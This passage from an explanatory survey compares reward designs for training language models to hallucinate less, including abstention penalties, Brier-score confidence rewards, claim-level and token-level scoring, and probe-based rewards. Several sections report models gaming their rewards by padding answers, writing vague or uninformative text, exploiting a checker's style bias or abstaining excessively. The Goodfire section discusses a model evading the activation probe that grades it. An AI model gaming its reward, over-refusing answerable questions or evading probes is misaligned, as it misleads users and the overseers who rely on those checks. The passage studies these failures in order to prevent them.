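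For most uses that would still be an improvement, since the untrained model was wrong ten times as often as it was right. But when the trained model attempted an answer, it was right only 40% of the time, below the break-even point of 50%. Wei and colleagues rank methods by accuracy minus hallucination rate, so a model that abstained on every question would score 0. TruthRL scored −1.7 here and R-Tuning −0.7. TruthRL's score on MuSiQue was also negative for Llama, with and without retrieval.

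### How large should the penalty be?

Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions −0.5 or +0.5 instead of 0, while keeping +1 for right and −1 for wrong. If an abstention is worth a, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > a, so the break-even chance is (1 + a)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 therefore correspond to penalties L of 1/3, 1 and 3. The last two columns give the resulting models' scores with no credit and with half a point for each abstention.

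| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Accuracy | Hallucination | Abstention | Score, no credit | Score, half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining strikes the best balance, but their main score also gives abstentions 0, so it favours a model trained with that reward. If each abstention earns half a point, a weighting they use elsewhere to compare methods, the model trained with +0.5 scores highest. Training with a given value for abstentions tends to produce the best model for that value, and the data don't show which value is right.

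In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried a wider range of penalties. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The share of right answers for L = 10 is calculated from their other figures.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
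| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 avoided five wrong answers in every 100 questions and lost only one right answer. Raising it from 1 to 10 avoided another 3.5 wrong answers but lost about 25 right ones, which is worth doing only if a wrong answer does about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

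Very large penalties for wrong answers can make training fail altogether. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With penalties of 1 to 5, the model's error rate fell below 2%, and it abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, it was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles by about step 80, but had gone back to answering most of them by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

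A possible reason is that most attempts fail early in training, so abstaining earns a higher reward on average for nearly every question. Under GRPO, a group made up entirely of abstentions has no effect on the model, because every response gets the same reward. The model then never learns to solve the puzzle, though it could have. The model with a penalty of 10 presumably still made enough attempts to recover.

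Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a wrong-answer penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets the confidence thresholds for answering at 50% and 99%. But the same chatbot may get both kinds of question, and a model trained with one penalty learns only one threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to read the penalty from the prompt, but it adjusted only weakly and didn't match the models trained for one penalty each.

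Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the stated threshold, and it abstained too often even when the threshold was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty.

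### Rewarding a stated probability

Alternatively, the model can give its best answer and a probability, q, that the answer is right. The developer or the user can then choose a threshold and hide any answer whose q falls below it. This works only if the model reports q honestly, so the reward must be highest, on average, when it does.

An obvious reward can encourage a model to overstate its confidence. Suppose the model states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is q for a right answer and −q for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is q(2p − 1), so a model that is 60% likely to be right does best by claiming to be certain.

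Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward based on the *Brier score*, a measure from weather forecasting. Let v be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$r=v-(q-v)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. Averaged over the two outcomes, the reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2$$

If p is the probability that the model is right and q is the probability it states, the slope of the average score with respect to q is 2p − 2q, so the average score peaks at q = p. A model that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.36 on average if it says 60%, 0.27 if it says 90% or 30%, and 0.20 if it says 100%. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if stating the honest probability gives a higher average score than stating any other.

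At q = p the average reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that adding the calibration term does not reduce accuracy. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. The logarithmic score, ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, also makes honesty optimal. But if it replaces the Brier term, an honest answer at 60% earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. An absurd answer with a stated probability of 0% earns 0, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. With the Brier term, the absurd answer still earns 0, but the honest answer earns 0.36.

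Wu and colleagues reached the same formula from the confidence threshold. For a threshold t, they scale the reward to +1 for right, −1 for wrong and 2t − 1 for abstaining. The model states q, and the system counts the response as an answer if t is at most q and as an abstention otherwise. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^q(2v-1)\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=2vq-q^2$$

which equals the reward of Damani and colleagues for both right and wrong answers. In effect, the Brier reward trains a model for every penalty at once, with equal weight on each threshold. Putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 gives a reward closer to the logarithmic score, which Wu and colleagues cap so that it stays finite.

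### Honest numbers on familiar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the examples to make the answers uncertain. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and on six tests not used in training.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE (points) | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE (points) |
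|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model was no more likely to give the higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one. With the Brier reward, when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time.

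The prompt improved calibration less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 9 points even without that analysis.

The 21-point error on unfamiliar tests is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, so their probabilities added up to more than 100%.

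Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. Its accuracy was 39.5% with the Brier reward and 36.1% with a right-or-wrong reward. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 79% to 90%. For GPT-5, from 2025, it was 71%.

They also report that their small model beat GPT-5 at reducing hallucination, with a score of about 0.80 against 0.21. To get the score, they divide the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, by the ratio when the model answers everything, and take the logarithm. The small model's ratio improved by a factor of 2.2 and GPT-5's by 1.2. But GPT-5 got 68% of the problems right when it answered everything, so it ended with about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one, and the small model with about 1.5. This is good evidence that the small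 model had learned which of its answers to distrust, but a user who wanted fewer false answers would still have been better off with GPT-5.

This skill transferred only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the small model's calibration error fell from 82 points to 46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the small model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have been around 52%. A user who took those numbers literally would have been badly misled, although the model's confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56%.

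Stating a probability also doesn't remove a false answer. Wei and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated model that always answers will still give wrong answers to questions beyond its knowledge. The hallucination rate falls only when someone applies a threshold and withholds the answers below it. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained with a fixed penalty scored higher than a thresholded Brier-style model whenever the scoring penalized errors, and about the same when it didn't. However, the fixed penalty requires a separate model for each threshold.

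### Questions that have no answer

Shi and colleagues tried to undo the hallucination tax by changing the training questions. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, make some of the maths problems unanswerable by deleting a condition or making it vague. These replaced 10% of the training set. On an unanswerable problem, the reward was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. On an answerable problem, it was still 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

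| Model | Abstention, unanswerable word problems | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

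In each cell, the left figure is for ordinary training and the right figure is for training with the mixture. Three of the four models learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions, including factual ones such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems. Accuracy fell by 5 points or less on GSM8K, but by up to 10 on AMC 2023, a harder competition set with only 40 problems.

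This reward has no explicit penalty for wrong answers, but including unanswerable problems creates a threshold below which abstaining scores better than answering. If a fraction m of the training problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, abstaining scores m on average and answering scores (1 − m)p, where p is the model's chance of getting an answerable problem right. Abstaining therefore scores better when p is below m/(1 − m). This threshold is 11% when 10% of problems are unanswerable, 43% at 30%, and 100% at 50%. A real model can often spot a missing condition, which weakens the effect, but the calculation fits what Shi and colleagues saw as they raised the share of unanswerable problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% without the unanswerable ones.

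A model may also learn to spot missing conditions without learning where its own knowledge ends. A question about where a minor poet was born has no missing condition, even if the model doesn't know the answer. Shi and colleagues argue that their models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, and cite the factual questions as evidence. But those questions were all unanswerable, and every answerable test was on maths or closely related reasoning, so a model that abstained on every factual question would have scored 100% on them.

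Some of the training labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten and judged 87% of them properly unanswerable. On some of the rest, the model being trained could have found a valid answer and received no reward for it.

### The answer key

All these rewards depend on a known right answer, and a penalty makes marking errors more damaging. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model hallucinated on only 3.6% of CRAG questions, but its accuracy was about zero because it abstained on nearly every question.

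They attribute this to the judge's better handling of nuance. A rule that compares text may reject "the United States" if the key has "USA". Suppose a model is right 70% of the time but the checker accepts only 60% of its right answers. Then 42% of its answers are marked right, which is below the 50% threshold at L = 1, so the model gets more reward on average by abstaining. With a right-or-wrong reward, the same checker would slow learning but wouldn't favour abstention. Large penalties leave little room for such mistakes. At L = 9, if the checker rejects 10% of right answers, even a model that is always right just breaks even.

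Marking wrong answers as right teaches the model to hallucinate. For example, a judge without a reference answer may give the model a full point for inventing a plausible birthplace for the poet.

Developers need the answer key only during training, so abstaining has to carry over to questions without one. After TruthRL training on CRAG, Llama was right on 70% of the CRAG questions it tried to answer from memory. On tests it hadn't trained on, the share was 64% for HotpotQA, 59% for NaturalQuestions and 34% for MuSiQue. The model abstained more after training on all of them, but on MuSiQue, where it could answer the fewest questions correctly, it still answered many when it should have abstained.

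## How is a long answer scored when only some of its claims are true?

A biography of a minor poet may contain eight true claims and two false ones. The three-valued reward, which marks a whole response as right, wrong or "I don't know", can't describe such an answer. Developers therefore score long answers claim by claim, as Tian and colleagues did when they ranked biographies for DPO. In reinforcement learning, the scoring has to run on every answer the model samples. It usually takes four steps:

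1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, such as "She was born in Leeds."
2. A search engine, or a store of documents collected in advance, returns passages related to each claim.
3. Another language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
4. A formula combines the verdicts into a reward.

The formula in the last step largely determines what the model learns to write.

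### Eight true claims and two false ones

A long answer can be scored by the share of its claims that are true, by the number of true claims minus the number of false ones, or by an all-or-nothing reward of 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise. The table applies these three simple formulas to the poet's biography and to some altered versions of it.

| Answer | Share true | True minus false | All-or-nothing |
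|---|---|---|---|
| Eight true claims, two false | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |
| The two false claims deleted | 1.00 | 8 | 1 |
| One true claim only | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten easy facts added to the original | 0.90 | 16 | 0 |
| No claims at all | undefined | 0 | 1 |

Deleting the false claims raises the score under every formula, as it should. But if the reward is the share of claims that are true, a single safe sentence scores as well as eight true claims with no false ones. Adding a claim raises the expected share only if the claim's chance of being true is higher than the current share, which is 80% here, so a model would expect a higher score if it left out a date it is 70% sure of. It can also raise its score to 0.9 without fixing either error by adding ten well-known facts about Victorian England.

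Subtracting the number of false claims from the number of true ones removes the incentive to be brief, but it rewards padding, because any claim with more than a 50% chance of being true adds to the expected score. Twenty claims that are each 60% likely to be true would add four points on average, along with eight more false statements. Deducting L points for each false claim raises the threshold to L/(1 + L), as it does for short answers, but adding easy facts still raises the score because they are almost certain to be true.

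With an all-or-nothing reward, adding claims to an answer can only lower its chance of being rewarded. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with one claim earns the reward 95% of the time, one with ten claims 60% and one with 20 claims 36%. The reward can also be too rare to learn from. When each of 20 claims has only an 80% chance of being true, about 91% of groups of eight answers contain no fully correct one, so all eight get the same reward and GRPO can't learn from the differences between them.

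All three formulas reward vague wording, because a vague claim is more likely to be true than a precise one and counts just as much. The scores that Tian and colleagues used also rewarded it.

### Adding terms for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, added terms to the share of true claims to make it harder to exploit. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, first with SFT and then with GRPO. The reward is −1 if the response doesn't follow the required format, and otherwise

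$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\,\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{better than the reference answer})$$

where T is the number of claims and F the number that web searches support. The last term is μ if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise.

For the poet's biography, the first term is 8/11, or 0.73. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the scores of very short answers the most. One true claim alone scores 0.5, while eight true claims with no false ones score 0.89. The second term adds 0.022 to the biography's reward when λ is 0.01, and because of the logarithm, each additional fact adds less than the one before.

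The score includes the judge's preference because an answer can be detailed and accurate but useless. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and then making many correct statements about immigration law.

The table shows the results when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained models with different reward terms, averaged over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

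| Reward | λ | μ | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
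| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding only the detail term to the share raised both accuracy and the number of facts, but GPT-4o judged the answers worse. The model had padded them with general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term removed most of this padding, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the share alone.

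The main published result, a rise of 23.1 points in the share of supported claims, comes from the run with λ = 0, where the reward had no detail term. The average number of supported claims still rose by 23%. DPO on pairs ranked by the same checker reached almost the same share, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks each answer against a list of facts prepared before training, and also combines the result with a preference model's score, a reward for correct formatting and a penalty for excessive length.

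### One contradiction scores zero

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue that partial credit makes a factuality reward easy to exploit. Their *binary retrieval-augmented reward* is 0 if anything in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. A language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with eight passages, without splitting it into claims, and looks only for contradictions.

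They took training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, they searched the web in advance, using the answer recorded in WildChat as the query, and saved up to ten pages. They then trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and a drift penalty.

The table compares results for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the error rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and for short answers it is the share of questions answered wrongly. The last column is an average over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, including AlpacaEval, the test of general helpfulness.

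| Training | Long answers: wrong claims | Short answers: wrong | AlpacaEval | Ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, judge of general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The published 39.3% reduction in hallucination is the relative fall from 61.9% to 37.5%. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed false statements.

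Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in one sample answer, the quality judge's score rose by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain, declining to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA. Its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its accuracy over all PopQA questions fell by about two points, to 18.0%. When the prompt required an answer, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts. Its rate of wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, a relative fall of 62%. The paper's summary gives the fall as 44.4%, but that is the difference in percentage points.

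The reward for an abstention is also 1, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so the reward alone would favour abstaining on everything. The drift penalty prevents this because it grows when the model abandons answers the original model gave with confidence. In one experiment with a weak penalty, the model exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty stopped this. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%.

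### Is all-or-nothing really better?

For long answers, the binary reward outperformed a continuous reward based on the share of supported claims by about 3 points with Qwen3-8B and 9 points with Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval scores differed much more, at 53.9 with the binary reward and 42.2 with the continuous one. But the continuous reward, as the paper describes it, had no relevance term. Llama 3.1 8B also lost helpfulness when trained on the share alone and regained it when the reward included relevance. It would be fairer to compare the binary reward with one that combines the share of supported claims and relevance.

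The early-stopping rule may also have favoured the binary reward. The model trained on the share of supported claims lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score, more than twice the 10% limit, which suggests the limit did not constrain both runs equally.

Other variants show that a score of 0 or 1 isn't enough on its own. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 whenever at least half the claims had support, and the model's general answers still got worse. When they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the model added correct but less relevant statements. When the checker rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's bias towards certain styles. The version that worked combined a judgement of the whole answer with a strict pass-or-fail score.

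In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B to answer questions using a supplied text. They trained each model on three datasets, once with an all-or-nothing reward and once with the share of correct claims as the reward. The all-or-nothing models preserved less information in five of the six comparisons and were less faithful to the source in four. On RAGTruth, a set of varied tasks with source documents, 21.3% of the all-or-nothing Qwen3-4B model's answers kept enough information, against 50.9% when the reward was the share of correct claims.

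Li, Guo and colleagues penalised claims that the text did not support, while the binary retrieval-augmented reward penalises only contradictions. Requiring support for every claim makes long answers more likely to be penalised.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer a reward of 1 if a reference text supported every claim in it, and 0 otherwise. They deducted 0.2 for garbled or repetitive writing, and up to 0.2 if the answer contained little information. A bare but correct answer therefore scored higher (0.8) than a detailed answer with a single error (0).

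The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that are correct.

| Test | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (supplied text) | 47.1% → 79.4% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| FactScore (biographies from memory) | 5.0% → 44.2% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact (other topics from memory) | 38.0% → 73.0% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

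The model gave more correct information than before only on FactScore. On FACTS Grounding, it gave about half as much as before. Refusals also count as answers with no false claim, and people who read the FactScore answers found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the questions. Refusals could therefore account for most of the 44.2%.

Wang and colleagues also saw a model become more cautious before it became more accurate. The hallucination rate of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rose noticeably only after the hallucination rate had levelled off.

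### Putting the penalty on the wrong words

GRPO has the same weakness as DPO because it applies one reward to every word of an answer, true or false. Li, Guo and colleagues found that on average only 2.8% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions were hallucinated. Most of the penalty for stating a wrong percentage therefore falls on words that contain no error.

Token-level rewards address this problem. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, describe a method called RLFH. A judge model splits each sentence of an answer into statements and compares them with Wikipedia. It gives each statement one of five labels: correct, hedged but correct, vague, hedged but wrong, or wrong. It also rates how informative each statement is on a scale from 1 to 5. The reward for truth is

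$$r_{\text{truth}}=\alpha\,f(\text{truth label})\,|g(\text{informativeness})|$$

where f is positive for true statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, and g gives more weight to statements that matter more. A second reward, for informativeness, grows with the logarithm of the total information in each sentence. Software matches every statement to the words it came from and places the truth reward on its last token. PPO then trains the model on these separate rewards.

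RLFH raised the FactScore of Vicuna 7B, a 2023 open model, from 0.569 to 0.655 on HotpotQA questions and from 0.347 to 0.474 on biographies. But the share of HotpotQA questions the model answered fell from 91% to 65%. Wen, Lu and colleagues think this overstates the loss, because their grader searches for certain words and may count a hedged answer as a refusal. The average number of wrong facts on HotpotQA rose from 6.3 to 8.3, but the score still improved because the number of correct facts rose faster, from 7.4 to 13.1.

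Finer rewards raised the FactScore only slightly, from 0.639 with one reward per response to 0.645 with one per sentence and 0.655 with one per statement, and the share of questions answered fell at each step. The choice of judge had a larger effect. When Vicuna 7B judged its own answers, the FactScore reached 0.697, but the number of correct facts dropped to 4.2. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) made this self-judging part of the method in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, and gave the judge outside documents to consult.

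Token-level rewards can still encourage bad habits. A penalty for false tokens alone makes writing less safer, and a fixed bonus for true tokens makes padding profitable. BALTO sets the bonus so that the two always cancel. If an answer has N⁻ hallucinated tokens and N⁺ tokens in true claims, the advantages are

$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{for a hallucinated token}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a true claim}\\ 0 & \text{for any other token}\end{cases}$$

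Suppose the eight true claims about the poet contain 80 tokens, and four tokens cause the two errors. Each wrong token gets −1, and each token in a true claim gets 4/80, or +0.05. The total is −4 + 4 = 0. An answer with no errors gets no bonus, so adding easy facts to it doesn't raise its score.

BALTO also penalises as few words as possible. If the percentage is the only error in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it penalises just "11.4%".

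The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, the set of financial questions. An answer is faithful if it has no hallucination, and informative if it keeps enough of the information in the untrained model's answer.

| Training | Faithful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | reference |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 91.7% | 51.1% |
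| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| BALTO without the bonus | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| BALTO with a fixed bonus of 1 | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| BALTO, penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% |

Removing the balance did a lot of damage. With a fixed bonus, the model kept more information but hallucinated in half its answers.

BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six combinations of model and dataset, but its answers still lost detail. Li, Guo and colleagues calculate an overall score by multiplying the percentages for faithfulness and informativeness, counting the untrained model as 100% informative. For Qwen3-4B, the smaller model, training lowered this score on two of the three datasets, from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. A bank might still prefer the trained model because it is more faithful.

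### Correct answers reached by false steps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and a reward for the final answer applies equally to every step. Suppose a model is given an article with the opening dates of a company's two factories, Leeds in 1998 and York in 2004, and is asked which factory is older. The model may misread the Leeds date as 1989 and still answer "Leeds". This answer is correct and earns a reward of 1, which also makes the misreading more likely.

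In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, news articles with questions. The articles supported 67.4% of the model's answers, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning had no unfaithful sentences. Many of the unfaithful sentences were transitional or irrelevant. When the researchers counted only the steps most relevant to the answer, 39.1% of the chains had no unfaithful steps.

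To find out whether the false steps mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions about them. In the factory example, such a question would be "When did the Leeds factory open?" The model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of these questions. The rate would probably be lower for false steps in general, because the researchers chose the question that caused the most errors from five candidates for each case.

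Training with a reward for the final answer made the final answers more faithful but the reasoning less faithful. Nie and colleagues propose FaithRL, which checks every sentence of the reasoning against the supplied text. If the final answer is wrong, every reasoning token gets −1. If it is right, each faithful sentence gets +1 and each unfaithful one gets −1. The method also cuts the reasoning off at the first unfaithful sentence and has the model write a new continuation from there. Both versions start the same way, so comparing their rewards isolates what went wrong after that point.

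A model can earn the +1 with faithful sentences that contribute nothing to the answer. FaithRL therefore deducts points when a sentence closely repeats an earlier one, and also penalizes repeated phrases.

FaithRL raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of faithful answers from 66.2% to 79.8%, averaged over five datasets, compared with 77.3% for GRPO with a final-answer reward. The accuracy score was 62.3 with FaithRL and 38.7 with GRPO. Rewarding individual sentences wasn't enough, because most of the benefit depended on the second continuation. Without it, faithfulness was 67.2%, one percentage point above the untrained model.

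These models were small and had a text to check against. When Wang and colleagues checked the full reasoning of larger models, results improved on FACTS Grounding but worsened on LongFact, where the model answers from memory. They suspect that the judge mistook tentative steps for final claims. If a model writes "perhaps 1989, but the article gives 1998", its reasoning is sound, but a checker that extracts "1989" would penalise it. As a compromise, they had the model summarise its reasoning and checked the summary.

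### A reward from inside the model

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* replaces most of the searching with *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting and training models, used Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Its researchers first had Gemini 2.5, a larger Google model, check Gemma's claims with web searches. They used the resulting labels to train the probes, which then worked in sequence:

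1. One probe finds the names, dates and other details that might be hallucinated.
2. Another decides whether each one is.
3. When it flags a detail, Gemma writes several possible corrections or retractions.
4. Two further probes grade these, one for corrections and one for retractions, and the grades become the reward.

With all components in use, including a choice among 32 sampled interventions, the hallucination rate fell by 58% on 999 test prompts. About 10 points of that came from the trained model writing fewer hallucinations in the first place, and another 12.5 came from fixing individual errors. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which kept later sentences from building on an early mistake.

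Without these inline interventions, the reduction was 31%. The untrained Gemma achieved about the same reduction with the monitoring and inline interventions. A developer who used the trained model without the probes should therefore expect a much smaller reduction than 58%.

If a model's reward depends on a probe of its activations, the model could learn to evade the probe. Training could change the activations so that the probe no longer detects false claims, while the model keeps making them. Goodfire guarded against this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model while that copy processes the text written by the model in training. The trained model therefore can't increase its reward by changing its own activations unless its text changes too.

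After training, the probes worked as well on the new model's activations as on the original's, and choosing among samples by probe score still improved the corrections. These tests suggest that the design kept the probes working over about 360 training steps. They don't establish Goodfire's broader conclusion that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations, because using a frozen copy removed the reward for changing representations. They also don't show what would happen if the probes read the activations of the model in training, or whether the model would learn, in a longer run, to write false sentences that the frozen copy represents as true.

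Probes also can't check a claim against facts the model lacks. If Gemma has consistently learned the wrong birthplace for the poet, its activations may look the same as for a true claim.

### Missing evidence, wrong verdicts and cost

The binary retrieval-augmented reward checks only for contradictions, so it can accept claims the model made up. If no web page gives the poet's birthplace, for example, "She was born in Leeds" passes whether or not it is true. A checker that required support would reject the sentence even if it were true. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded prompts for which they found fewer than three documents, which makes the training labels more reliable but leaves out obscure subjects, where a model is most likely to make things up. Their saved pages also came from searches based on an earlier answer, so they may not cover new claims the model makes.

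The judge makes mistakes even when it has the evidence. Li, Guo and colleagues had people check their judge on 90 answers. It caught 92.4% of the hallucinated claims, but 18.7% of the claims it flagged were not hallucinated. If one claim in ten is false, the judge wrongly flags about 2.4% of true claims. An all-or-nothing reward therefore penalizes longer answers. If the mistakes are independent, an answer with ten claims, all true, passes 78% of the time, and one with 40 true claims passes only 38% of the time.

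False alarms may also do more harm than missed errors. On the financial questions, randomly dropping 20% of the hallucination labels lowered BALTO's overall score from 53.6 to 48.7, while marking 20% of the true tokens as hallucinated lowered it to 33.2.

Checking claims is also slow and expensive. VeriScore, the claim checker used in the reward with detail and relevance terms, originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by processing claims in parallel, but their checker needed 32 high-end GPUs, while training used 40. Reading the whole answer once, as the binary reward does, was two to four times as fast as checking its claims separately. Goodfire spent about $2,500 on its training run and estimates that the same money would have paid for only three to five training steps with Gemini and web search as the judge.

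Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human checking because of its cost. They used the faster version of VeriScore for training and the original for their final tests. Both versions follow the same procedure, so errors that it misses could raise both the reward and the test score.

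## How can one tell a more accurate model from a more cautious one?

A lower hallucination rate can mean that a model answers more questions correctly, abstains more often or, in long answers, makes fewer claims. The hypothetical model described earlier got 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong. The table shows three ways training could halve its wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share attempted | Wrong among attempted | Old model's error at that share |
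|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Learned more facts | 65 | 15 | 20 | 80% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
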